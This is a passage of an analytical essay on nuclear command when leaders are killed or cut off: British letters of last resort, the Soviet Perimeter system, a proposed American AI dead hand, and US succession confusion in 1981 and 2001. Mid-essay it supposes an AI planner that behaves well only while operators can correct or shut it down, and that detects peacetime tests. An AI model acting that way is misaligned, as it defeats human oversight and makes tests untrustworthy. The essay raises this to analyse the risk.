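The letter has strengths as a record of what a leader wants. An elected person writes it in calm conditions after a briefing, and each successor has to think the question through again. Lyndon Johnson's fallback instructions, by contrast, went unchanged for four years with a serious mistake in them. But his advisers found it because they could read the instructions. If a tired prime minister writes something ambiguous or badly mistaken, nobody will notice until a captain opens the envelope.

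The prime minister also cannot know, when writing the letter, who will attack. Hennessy's planner described retaliation as an order to "take out Moscow", or the capital of whichever other country had started the war. British missiles have had no preset targets since 1994, and Gower infers that each submarine carries the information needed to strike a wide range of countries. The captain would have to choose among them, perhaps after days of hearing nothing. Naval Gazing replies that only a major nuclear power could destroy Britain so thoroughly. That narrows the list of suspects, but possibly not to one country.

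The prime minister also cannot know who will survive an attack. One reader of the blog pointed out that a few warheads on London and the main command sites could kill everyone with authority over the submarines and leave most of the population alive, at the mercy of an invader. The blog's author thought that a captain would then hear plenty of radio traffic and should contact whoever was in charge. The reader doubted that any survivor would have the authority to order a launch, or that a submarine could verify who was speaking. If a letter orders retaliation on the assumption that the country has been destroyed, carrying it out might bring a second attack on the survivors.

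The hardest thing for the prime minister to foresee is what retaliation would still achieve. It cannot deter an attack that has already happened. It might stop the enemy from destroying what remains of an ally, or it might only kill millions of people who had no say in the war.

A longer letter could deal with some of this by listing cases, but the captain would still have to work out which one applied. Sending the submarine to an ally would deal with more of it, because a surviving American president would probably know who had attacked and whether the war was still going on. But the president would decide in the interests of the United States, and would have Britain's missiles as well as his own.

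### "Use your own judgment"

A captain whose letter leaves the decision to his own judgement has to work out who attacked and whether firing could still protect anyone. He also has to decide whether anything the dead government stood for justifies the killing, and nobody will review his decision.

Gower holds that a captain on distant patrol can never know enough to judge whether a launch is necessary or lawful, so the politicians who order it are responsible. Forsyth replies that under the Nuremberg principles an order does not excuse the person who carries it out. Both are discussing orders from a living prime minister. If the letter tells the captain to use his own judgment, he has no order to excuse him, and the responsibility seems to fall on him even though, by Gower's account, he cannot know enough to bear it. The best defense of leaving the decision to him is that by then nobody else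 in Britain knows more than he does.

The navy can also point to how it chooses its captains. *The Franchise of the Deep*, a chapter by Hennessy and James Jinks, describes the five-month course that every candidate must pass after ten to fifteen years of experience. Candidates take turns in command while frigates hunt them, and toward the end the instructor lets them operate outside the normal safety rules. Those who fail may never board a British submarine again. One former captain calls the job "almost the last bastion of mission command", the practice of telling an officer what to achieve and letting him decide how.

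But "use your own judgment" also leaves the captain to decide what to achieve, which the course does not test. For that decision, Britain relies on him being a decent person who grew up in the country he is deciding for. It also relies on his crew. British missiles have no lock that needs a government code, but a launch takes several people, and they could refuse. Some officers apparently expect captains to use their judgment whatever the letter contains. Arms Control Wonk reports a suggestion from senior naval figures that a captain might do so even if the letter orders him to retaliate.

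An AI planner could go through far more drills than any officer. Its designers could cut it off from its leaders in ten thousand simulated wars and study what it did. But these drills would mostly show how well it pursued an aim that somebody had given it. If told to use its own judgment, it would have to draw an aim from its training, most likely to continue the campaign it was already fighting. A captain can decide that the war is over because he is sick of it or because he thinks of the families in the target city, but it is unclear what would lead a planner to the same conclusion. Several copies of the same model would not replace the crew, since they would probably make the same mistakes.

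The planner could instead take the instruction to mean "do what your leaders would have wanted". The example of Callaghan and Healey shows that this might give the planner little guidance. If it weighed both men's views equally, it might choose a small strike, which neither had proposed.

Another reader of Naval Gazing observed that the letters can work only if the crew will obey lawful orders even when they could get away with breaking them. If Britain were destroyed, there would be no court-martial. An AI planner that behaved well only because its operators could correct it or shut it down would lose its reason to do so when the instruction took effect. Peacetime tests might not reveal this, because the operators are still there and the planner may be able to detect that.

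Unlike a prime minister writing to a captain she has never met, leaders can ask an AI planner beforehand what it would do in a few hundred specific cases, correct the answers they dislike, and lock the result against later changes. The planner would then have detailed guidance that the leaders had checked, instead of an instruction to use its own judgment. War would still produce cases that nobody had asked about. For those, the leaders could limit the planner's judgment to choices that a later government could undo, such as where to hide its forces and how long to keep listening.

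## The Soviet Perimeter system and the proposal for an American AI version

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system Westerners often call the Dead Hand. It could order nuclear retaliation after an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. It used sensors, a few officers in a bunker, and rockets that carried radio transmitters, whereas Britain relies on a letter and a captain who has time to listen before he acts.

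### Why Moscow feared a decapitation strike

Soviet officials thought the United States was preparing to strike first, according to nearly all of those interviewed in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Satellite photographs added to the fear because they showed American missile silos close together under fairly light cover. The Soviet high command concluded that such exposed weapons must be meant for a first strike.

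A missile from a silo in the United States needed about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. In late 1983 the United States began basing Pershing II missiles much closer, in West Germany. A Soviet leader warned of an attack might have had six to ten minutes to decide what to do, according to a Daily Kos post (2009) that seems to follow David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. But the missiles in Germany can't have been the original reason for Perimeter, which Blair (1993) dates to the 1970s in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*.

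An older reason was that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, explains the plan in a working paper (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so Moscow expected many to survive, but the surviving missiles would be useless if nobody could order them to fire. Soviet radars also detected incoming missiles too late for leaders to count on firing before they hit. An attacker therefore had more to gain from killing the leaders and cutting their communications than from hitting the silos.

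Eisenhower had dealt with a similar weakness by giving his commanders authority in advance. Blair (2014) writes that this was "anathema" in the centralized Soviet system, so the Soviets dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter.

### From the switch to the rockets

In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which let a launch order travel through the system. This command also authorized at least one reserve command post to issue a launch order itself if certain conditions were met. Sending the preliminary command probably required a conference call between the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, the top military command. In Blair's account, the General Staff activated the system by sending part of the codes that unlock the missiles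 to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow.

The bunker then monitored for nuclear explosions. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND Corporation report by Barrett, lists sensors for light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and air pressure. Other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked.

According to the Daily Kos post, three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist of three questions: had the leadership switched the system on, had all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders stopped, and was there seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes? If all three answers were yes, the officers could launch the retaliation.

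According to Blair, the bunker then sent a launch order with unlock codes through a buried low-frequency antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away. Command rockets took off from those sites and flew over the missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting the order. The missiles below could fire without help from their crews.

In a test on November 13, 1984, a command rocket rose from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed an order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which launched 40 minutes after the rocket and flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence watched the test but at first saw nothing unusual in it. Perimeter went on combat duty the next year, according to a West Hawaii Today (2012) column about Valery Yarynich, the Soviet colonel assigned to make the troubled system work. Yarynich later wrote a book on nuclear command that Podvig and Barrett both draw on.

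### Detecting that the leaders are gone

None of these accounts describes a way to detect a leader's death. A dead line meant only that the bunker had lost contact with the General Staff. The staff might still have been alive at one of several backup command centers, and might even have been arranging a ceasefire.

Perimeter also required a nuclear explosion, so an ordinary radio failure could not meet its conditions. Such a failure may have been enough under the American instructions to the Atlantic commander. But one bomb could meet both of Perimeter's conditions. Barrett imagines terrorists setting off a nuclear weapon near Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The blast trips the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters, as well as ordinary radio and television. The official inside can launch at the United States within the next hour but has no way to learn anything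 more, including that another bomb went off near Washington two minutes before the one he felt.

Living leaders would have had more latitude than the checklist suggests. Podvig writes that they might not have retaliated against a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. A checklist that requires only evidence of nuclear strikes does not make that allowance. An AI planner that had to infer the loss of its leaders could require more evidence, such as explosions at several command sites and silence from people who do not depend on the same cables. It could also keep checking, because a failed link may work again within an hour.

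### How much was automatic

Blair's 1993 account, based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, is the most alarming. In it, a small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and the machinery does everything else, including composing the launch order. In most other accounts, the crew decides whether to launch. Barrett says a human operator would decide, with little information beyond the system's own readings. According to War on the Rocks, if the system cannot reach the leadership, it passes launch authority to the lower-level official who operates it.

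The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automated is a 1985 Soviet document quoted in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In the document, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. He is unlikely to have written this if Perimeter, which entered service that year, was already such a system. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead to Our Autonomous Doomsday*, Hoffman also found that the Soviets considered full automation in the early 1980s. Podvig concludes that the system never operated in that mode, but adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew had.

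Some of the disagreement may come from confusing the automatic firing of missiles with an automatic decision to fire them. Podvig accepts that missiles could fire without their local crews, but a person could still have decided to send the order.

Bypassing the crews removed a safeguard against false orders. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically ordered about thirty command centers of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the rest recognized the order as a mistake. A false order from a command rocket would have gone straight to the missiles, without a crew to question it.

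Perimeter probably still exists. Interfax, citing a former head of Russia's missile forces, reported that it had been modernized, and the blog Russian Defense Policy translated the report. In February 2025 Podvig wrote that present procedures may differ from the Soviet ones, but that the reasons behind them have not changed. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also mentioned launching on "reliable data" that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. As of 2026, outsiders still can't tell how much of the decision Russia leaves to the crew.

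### The case for waiting, and the cost of secrecy

Perimeter may have made nuclear war less likely. Without it, a leader warned of incoming missiles had only minutes to choose between firing on a warning that might be false and waiting, perhaps losing the ability to fire. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the system would not launch. Barrett suggests that the intended audience was Soviet rather than American, since generals who trusted the system would feel less need to strike first or to launch on warning.

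The Soviets could wait because they did not need many of their missiles to survive an attack. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, planners expected only about 15 percent of mobile launchers to survive, but expected those to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

It is hard to show that Perimeter calmed anyone. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode for a visiting party official. The computer sent an alarm about a Chinese missile attack to every higher command center, and the army command cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Nobody started the launch procedure, even though Perimeter was not yet in service. Blair says that the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning, while Podvig denies that it was ever the main option. If Blair is right, Perimeter supplemented a dangerous policy that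 it could have replaced.

Switching the system on may also have been too easy. Because the preliminary command was not an order to fire, a nervous leadership could send it early. After that, a single explosion and a single broken communications link would be enough to give the officers in the bunker the authority to launch.

The other criticism is that the Soviets did not tell the Americans about Perimeter. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because Moscow has kept it secret. Belyakov's proposal included, in parentheses, "with a notification to the adversary", but the idea did not win enough support among Soviet leaders. North Korea has since publicly threatened automatic retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that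 it would not aim directly at Soviet leaders. If so, Perimeter protected those leaders better once the United States knew about it.

The first argument holds even if the system is secret, since a general can feel reassured by a system his enemy has never heard of. Secrecy also makes the system harder to trick, because an enemy who knows exactly which conditions trigger a launch knows which ones to fake or suppress.

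### False alarms and shared faults

To see how far a crew should trust its sensors, suppose the chance of a real nuclear strike on a given occasion is 1 in 10,000. If the strike is real, there is a 95 percent chance that all three sensors report it. If there is no strike, each sensor has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, so the chance that all three give a false alarm is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

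Out of 100 million such occasions, about 10,000 would involve a real strike, and all three sensors would go off in 9,500 of those. All three would also go off in about 100 of the 99,990,000 occasions without a strike. So when the crew sees three alarms, the chance that the strike is real is 9,500 out of 9,600, or about 99 percent.

If a single fault can also set off all three sensors together, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it produces about 10,000 more false alarms. The crew sees the same three lights, but now only 9,500 of about 19,600 such alarms are real, or 48.5 percent.

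The same calculation with other numbers shows what helps:

| Chance of a strike beforehand | Sensors | Chance of a shared fault | Chance that the strike is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | none | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 48.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 97.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% |

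A fourth sensor of the same quality is almost useless, because the shared fault triggers it too. Engineers would have to make the shared fault a hundred times rarer to restore most of the lost confidence.

These numbers are invented, but real warning systems can have shared faults. American and Russian systems check for launches with both satellites and radar, which screens out errors that affect only one of them. Barrett points out that this did not help in 1979, when a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack, or in 1980, when a faulty computer chip did something similar. Asteroid explosions can also be mistaken for nuclear ones. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and about one a year reaches 20 kilotons, roughly the size of the Nagasaki bomb. American satellites registered one over the Pacific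 in October 1990 as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Pentagon took months to work out what it was.

If a terrorist bomb exploded near Moscow, every sensor would correctly detect the explosion, but the crew could still be wrong about who caused it. The broken communications link would add little further evidence, because the same explosion would have broken it.

The last two rows of the table show why it matters that Perimeter was normally off. Three alarms are almost certainly false on a quiet day but probably mean war in a grave crisis. By switching the system on, leaders told the crew that they thought the danger was high. But their judgment could be mistaken, and a crisis also makes false alarms more likely. Barrett expects overloaded networks and more cyberattacks during one.

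An AI planner could do this arithmetic faster than any officer, but it would need an estimate of the chance that all its inputs share a fault. Engineers can estimate how often a chip fails from records of past failures, but they have no such records for an enemy trying to corrupt every input at once.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two deterrence specialists with experience in government or the military, made their proposal in August 2019. They were worried mainly about the speed of an attack. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, a land-based missile about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. They argue that a president may soon be unable to absorb a warning, choose a response and send the order in time.

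The proposal discusses three conventional remedies and a fourth option, AI. Under the conventional remedies, the United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, or put missiles near its rivals' borders until they agreed to negotiate. Under the AI option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces.

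As Lowther and McGiffin stress, their proposed system is quite different from Perimeter. The Soviet system waited for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, whereas theirs would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat, possibly before anything had exploded and while the president was alive and reachable. This resembles the looser condition in the American draft of February 1957, which let a commander act if he judged that there was no time to ask. Without Perimeter's check for explosions, the whole decision would rest on warning sensors.

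Lowther and McGiffin are more hesitant in the article than in its title. They admit that AI "is no panacea" and that a system cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program learns the board game Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country picks.

Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, replied a month later that warning time was not shrinking much (O'Brien, 2019, *Whither Skynet?*). Russia's new hypersonic glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary missile, so it gives more warning, though it hides its target. Russia's nuclear torpedo threatens coastal targets but cannot reach the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines threaten Washington, but they have done so for decades.

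O'Brien also doubted the data. Before a war an enemy will feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it will attack the satellites and networks that carry the reports. A Go program, by contrast, always has the exact position of the stones. AI has improved so much since 2019 that his doubts about whether a machine can handle ambiguous reports are now somewhat weaker, but his concern about the reports themselves still holds because good reasoning can't recover what a destroyed satellite would have detected.

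*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) also quotes political scientist Michael Horowitz, who said that no country has ever fought a nuclear missile war, so designers would have to train the system entirely on simulated attacks. It would then be hard to know whether the system had learned what a real attack looks like or what the simulator's creators imagined.

Horowitz also worried about the people who remained in charge, fearing that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment". In one experiment, pilots said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. But in the simulator they trusted it anyway, and later remembered other evidence that had not existed.

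Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning center on September 26, 1983, when the computer reported several American missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Popular accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger. Others would probably have recognized the error, and the leadership could at most have responded to a warning by sending the preliminary command.

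Petrov doubted the warning because he thought a surprise attack was unlikely, did not believe that the United States would start a war with a handful of missiles, and knew that the new system was unreliable. In terms of the calculation above, he started from a low chance of a strike and allowed for a shared fault. Designers could build both habits into an AI, but they would have to resist telling it that its sensors are excellent.

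Horowitz expected the United States to reject the idea because enough of its forces would survive any attack to retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin object that a country can launch a second strike only after suffering a first. That is true, but launching sooner would not stop missiles already on their way. It would help only if the prospect of it deterred the attack, and submarines at sea already provide much of that deterrence.

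O'Brien preferred cheaper measures, including mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, and even letters like the British ones. He wanted AI to help analyze intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba, but they did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that connected the photographs in time could have warned leaders who were planning an invasion.

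### Human control as policy

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The statement was one sentence in the readout, with no definition of control and no means of checking.

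Donald Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This seems to extend the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons, though "involved" is weaker than "control". Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*) describes the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and reports that neither government has explained how it will work.

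Both statements would allow a version of Perimeter in which the duty officers decide, since the officers are human. They would also allow an American system in which an AI assessed the attack, chose the response and asked a captain in a bunker to approve it. The captain would have a few minutes, no contact with anyone else, and no information except what the AI displayed. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would go further by keeping AI out of any decision to launch, but it does not settle which human should decide when the president is dead.

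## The American line of succession in 1981 and 2001

American law sets a line of succession, so if the president dies, another leader can look at what has happened and make a new decision. Eisenhower's instructions, the British letters and Perimeter instead left orders or permissions for someone to use after the leaders were gone.

In July 2026 President Trump announced that 1,000 missiles were "Locked and Loaded" and aimed at Iran in case its government assassinated him. If he died, Vice President JD Vance would immediately become commander in chief and could carry out the order, change it or ignore it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump suggests a standing order to attack Iran if it assassinates him*. Garrett Graff, who wrote a history of American plans for surviving a nuclear war, doubted that such a standing order would be legal and thought it would make more sense for Trump to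 tell Vance what he wanted done. Graff also said that the United States had never used a technical "dead man's switch", though Lyndon Johnson's Furtherance plan came close to one for a war in which nobody could reach a successor.

An AI planner built on this model would pass the dead president's wishes on to Vance and wait for his decision. It would first have to establish that Vance was the right person to ask.

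### Who comes next

If the president dies, the vice president becomes president under the 25th Amendment. The amendment also covers a president who is alive but unable to serve. Under Section 3, the president can sign a declaration that makes the vice president acting president until the president takes the powers back. Under Section 4, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president unable to serve. If the president disagrees, Congress decides.

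Congress set out the rest of the line in the *Presidential Succession Act of 1947*. If there is no vice president either, the Speaker of the House acts as president, then the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), then the members of the cabinet, starting with the secretary of state. All of them must resign their existing posts first. Harry Truman had asked for elected leaders to come before appointed ones, as Ornstein and Marshall recount in *Our Perilous Succession Process*. Congress worried that a Speaker might be far from Washington in an emergency, so the act lets a Speaker who was initially unavailable displace a cabinet member who is acting as president, which lawyers call "bumping".

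By custom, one cabinet member stays away when the president addresses Congress, so that a single attack cannot kill everyone in the line. There was no designated survivor for the White House Correspondents' Dinner on April 25, 2026, which a gunman attacked. Ornstein and Marshall point out that nearly the whole line was in the hotel ballroom. The exception was the president pro tempore, Charles Grassley, who was 92.

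The military chain of command differs from the line of succession. Orders normally go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander in the field. The vice president is first in line for the presidency but has no place in this chain while the president is in office. The secretary of defense is in the chain but only sixth in line for the presidency. In an emergency, the vice president and the secretary of defense could each plausibly think he is in charge.

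### The fear of decapitation

A successor also needs working communications with the forces. In 1981 the political scientist John Steinbruner argued that a small number of Soviet warheads could disable the American command system. Some bomber, submarine and missile crews would probably survive and could retaliate, but nobody could coordinate them. A new president might take the oath within minutes of such an attack but be unable to tell any of those crews to fire or to stop firing.

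For 30 years of the Cold War the United States kept command aircraft in the air around the clock, Graff told the Associated Press, and a general aboard one of them could take over launch orders if Washington was lost. This was closer to predelegation than to succession, because the general was not in line for the presidency. During the 1980s the government worked to make its command links harder to destroy and secretly rehearsed sending teams, each with a cabinet member who could act as president, to scattered sites. Britain's PEBBLE groups had much the same purpose.

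### March 30, 1981

John Hinckley shot Ronald Reagan outside a Washington hotel at about 2:30 p.m. Richard Allen, the national security adviser, gathered senior officials in the White House Situation Room and put his own tape recorder in the middle of the table. The Hoover Institution (2001) published parts of the transcript with Allen's commentary.

Vice President George Bush was flying over Texas in a plane without secure voice communications. According to CBS News, more Soviet submarines than usual were off the East Coast, and a Soviet invasion of Poland seemed possible that day. At about 3:30 Edwin Meese, the president's counselor, called from the hospital. He said that command authority rested with Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, while Bush was away, and that Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, should calm other governments.

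When Haig heard that Reagan was on the operating table, he told the room that "the helm is right here", meaning his own chair, "constitutionally, until the vice president gets here". Three people were ahead of him in the line of succession. Allen writes that the others knew this but saw no point in provoking a quarrel. Soon afterward, a press officer told reporters that he could not say who was running the government. Haig rushed upstairs and announced, "As of now, I am in control here, in the White House". He told the reporters that no alert measures were necessary. But Weinberger had put forces on standby, and was soon moving bomber crews to their planes to save about four minutes.

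The two men argued when Haig came back. Weinberger said that until Bush arrived, "the command authority is what I have". Haig replied, "You'd better read the Constitution", and added that they could get the vice president at any time.

Haig had misstated the line of succession, which did not apply anyway because Reagan was alive. Weinberger had a place in the military chain of command, but it was below a president who could no longer give him orders. Bush was the obvious person to ask, but he had no presidential powers until somebody transferred them to him. The White House counsel was preparing a letter to do that under Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Reagan's aides argued over whether to use it, and he never signed it, according to DocsTeach, a National Archives site that displays the document. Reagan had been awake on his way to surgery and asked his aides, "Who's minding the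 store?" Once he was under anesthetic, he could not use his powers and nobody else held them.

The Washingtonian (2011) describes how hospital staff cut off all of Reagan's clothes. He reportedly lost track of the card he would have used to prove his identity when ordering a nuclear launch. One participant in *Reagan Assassination Attempt Two-fer*, a message-board thread about the story, asked why this mattered if Reagan was in no condition to order anything. It mattered because the card only helps to identify its holder, so Reagan was still president without it and a stranger who picked it up would not have become president. The briefcase with the nuclear release codes raised a similar problem. Bush had one with him, but the officials in the Situation Room, who disagreed about who was in charge, sent for a duplicate from a White House closet and then had the codes in the room.

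Bush reached the White House at about seven that evening, and Reagan recovered. Allen insists that the group worked well together apart from a few flare-ups. Under the heading "It sounded like a putsch!", ADST's *Al Haig and the Reagan Assassination Attempt* (2014) quotes a State Department official who thought that Haig was right to tell the world that the American government was still functioning, and that only his sense of public relations was "abysmal".

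An AI planner following events that afternoon would have heard from Meese that Weinberger was in command and from Haig on television that he himself was. Meese and Haig were both senior officials whose identities were not in doubt. The planner could have rejected Haig's claim by checking the list of successors, but it could not have learned from the list that, for the moment, nobody could lawfully order a nuclear strike.

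### September 11, 2001

President George W. Bush was unhurt in al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, and kept his full authority all morning, but he had trouble reaching other officials. He was visiting a school in Florida when the second plane hit the World Trade Center, and his aircraft took off at about 9:54 without a fixed destination. According to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, he could not reach Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, for some time. Rumsfeld had gone out to the Pentagon parking lot to help with the rescue after a plane hit the building. Bush's line to Vice President Dick Cheney, who was in a shelter at the White House, kept cutting off.

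Cheney remembered calling Bush soon after he entered the shelter's conference room, probably at about 9:58. He said Bush had agreed that fighter pilots could shoot down an airliner that refused to turn away. Bush remembered this too, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, recalled hearing Cheney's side of such a call. But the Commission found no document recording it. Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were taking notes nearby, and neither noted a call at that point. The surviving records are incomplete, so the call could have happened without being recorded in them.

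Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney said yes, and said yes again a few minutes later when the aide said the plane was 60 miles away. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, had not heard of any earlier discussion with the president and suggested that Cheney call him to confirm. Cheney called Bush at 10:18, and two minutes later Bush's press secretary noted that Bush had authorized a shoot-down.

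If the earlier call took place, Cheney was passing on the president's decision; otherwise, he gave the order without the authority to do so, and Bush approved it afterward. Either way, he bypassed the normal chain of command, which does not run through the vice president, as the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* points out.

The plane was United 93, which had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers fought the hijackers. The Secret Service was relying on the plane's projected path. At about 10:30 Cheney authorized an attack on another aircraft a few miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

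The authorization reached the air defense headquarters for the Northeast at 10:31, in an instant message. The commander there did not pass it on because, he said, he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers held it back because they were unsure what the pilots should do with it. The pilots over Washington and New York had orders only to identify aircraft by type and tail number. At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that pilots had received the shoot-down order and that he understood they had already taken out a couple of aircraft, but neither was true.

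Other pilots received far more freedom to shoot than anyone in the military chain had approved. General David Wherley, who commanded the Air National Guard fighters at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, had heard secondhand that the Secret Service wanted planes in the air. He called and spoke to an agent who was on another phone with a colleague at the White House. The colleague said his instructions came from Cheney. Wherley sent up fighters "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. Bush and Cheney later said they had not known about these fighters, and the Commission found no evidence that the military's air defense headquarters knew either.

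By 10:45 two groups of fighters were circling the same city, one with no permission to shoot and the other with almost complete discretion. An AI planner connected to both groups could have detected the contradiction within seconds, but it would still have had to reach Bush or Rumsfeld to find out which rule they wanted.

The officers who held back the message may have prevented a disaster. One of that morning's warnings was about a Delta airliner that nobody had hijacked, and if a system had passed every order to the pilots instantly, they might have shot down innocent people. But waiting for clear instructions could also have been disastrous. The Commission estimated that United 93, if it had kept flying, would probably have reached Washington before 10:23, at least eight minutes before the authorization reached the air defense headquarters.

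### How a planner could recognize a successor

The country did not lose several of its leaders at once on either day. *Preserving Our Institutions* (2009) describes a scenario in which it does, and five people hold the president's powers in about a week. The report is by the Continuity of Government Commission, a private panel that Ornstein helped set up after the 2001 attacks. In the scenario, an attack destroys the Capitol during the president's annual address to Congress. The designated survivor, the secretary of agriculture, hesitates because the president may be alive, then takes the oath at 11 p.m. At noon the next day the Speaker, injured but able to work, displaces him. Two days later the president regains consciousness and soon resumes office, but then collapses again. An undersecretary of state fills in until newly appointed senators elect a president pro tempore, who takes over.

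An AI planner would need a list of successors that stays current from hour to hour. In the scenario, the secretary of agriculture and the Speaker both resigned to act as president, so each dropped out of the line for good when someone replaced him. Constitutional scholars disagree about whether acting cabinet secretaries, such as the undersecretary, belong on the list at all. An accurate list may also be useless if everyone on it is dead. This is a real danger because everyone in the line is based in Washington, as Ornstein stresses in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven’t Dealt with the Continuity Gaps* (2026). His commission proposed adding distinguished people from elsewhere, whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm.

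The planner would then have to confirm that the person contacting it is the one on the list. Wherley acted on a message that one agent relayed from another, and a phone call is even weaker evidence now that software can imitate voices convincingly. The government could issue each successor a code in advance and require someone at a different site to vouch for the caller. This would keep out most impostors, but it might also keep out a lawful successor whom nobody expected to need a code.

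Besides verifying a successor's identity, the planner would need evidence that the previous leader has lost authority. It could require confirmation of a death from named officials who have seen the body or the hospital records, and the 25th Amendment's signed declaration for a disability. But Section 4 of the amendment sets out a procedure only for a vice president. If the vice president is dead, the law does not specify how a Speaker or a cabinet member should establish that the president is unfit. The Continuity of Government Commission also found no clear answer to what happens if the secretary of agriculture takes over and the secretary of state turns out to have been alive but out of contact.

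Authority can also return to the president. During his three days in office, the Speaker in the scenario orders covert attacks in the Middle East and starts planning the invasion of two countries. An AI planner would have to record who ordered what and ask the returning president whether to continue, but the president might be too ill to give a sensible answer. In the scenario, the Speaker doubts that the president has recovered but keeps quiet because he thinks a public challenge would be too destabilizing.

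An AI war planner would also need a rule for when two people claim the presidency. In the scenario, the few surviving members of the House want to elect a new Speaker before the Senate can choose a president pro tempore, because whoever is chosen first becomes acting president. They rely on a House rule, still in force, that lets the survivors of a catastrophe count as a quorum. Brian Baird, a former congressman, called the rule "totally unconstitutional" in Roll Call's *‘What happens if we do die?’* (2026). The Supreme Court cannot settle the dispute because it needs six justices to issue a decision, and five of the nine are dead.

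A planner that refused to start new attacks for either claimant could still carry out any order both gave, such as a ceasefire. The planner could recognize only claimants who already held a code or whom a surviving part of the government had formally put forward, which would make it harder for an enemy to invent a second claimant.

### The power to choose a president

If the planner studied the law and obeyed whichever claimant had the stronger case, its decision would take effect at once, unlike a lawyer's opinion. The other claimant, the governors and the remaining judges would then have to decide whether to defy a rival who already commanded an air force. This problem would remain even if the planner were a better constitutional lawyer than anyone who survived the attack, as it might well be by now.

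The planner could influence policy even before it chose a claimant, and even if it had no interest in power. Claimants who knew or guessed what it was looking for would adjust their promises to suit it. If they thought it favored finishing the air campaign, each might promise to finish it. Ornstein describes a similar power in the bumping rule, which he says lets a Speaker "blackmail" a cabinet member acting as president by threatening to take the job. The Speaker can influence the acting president this way without taking the job.

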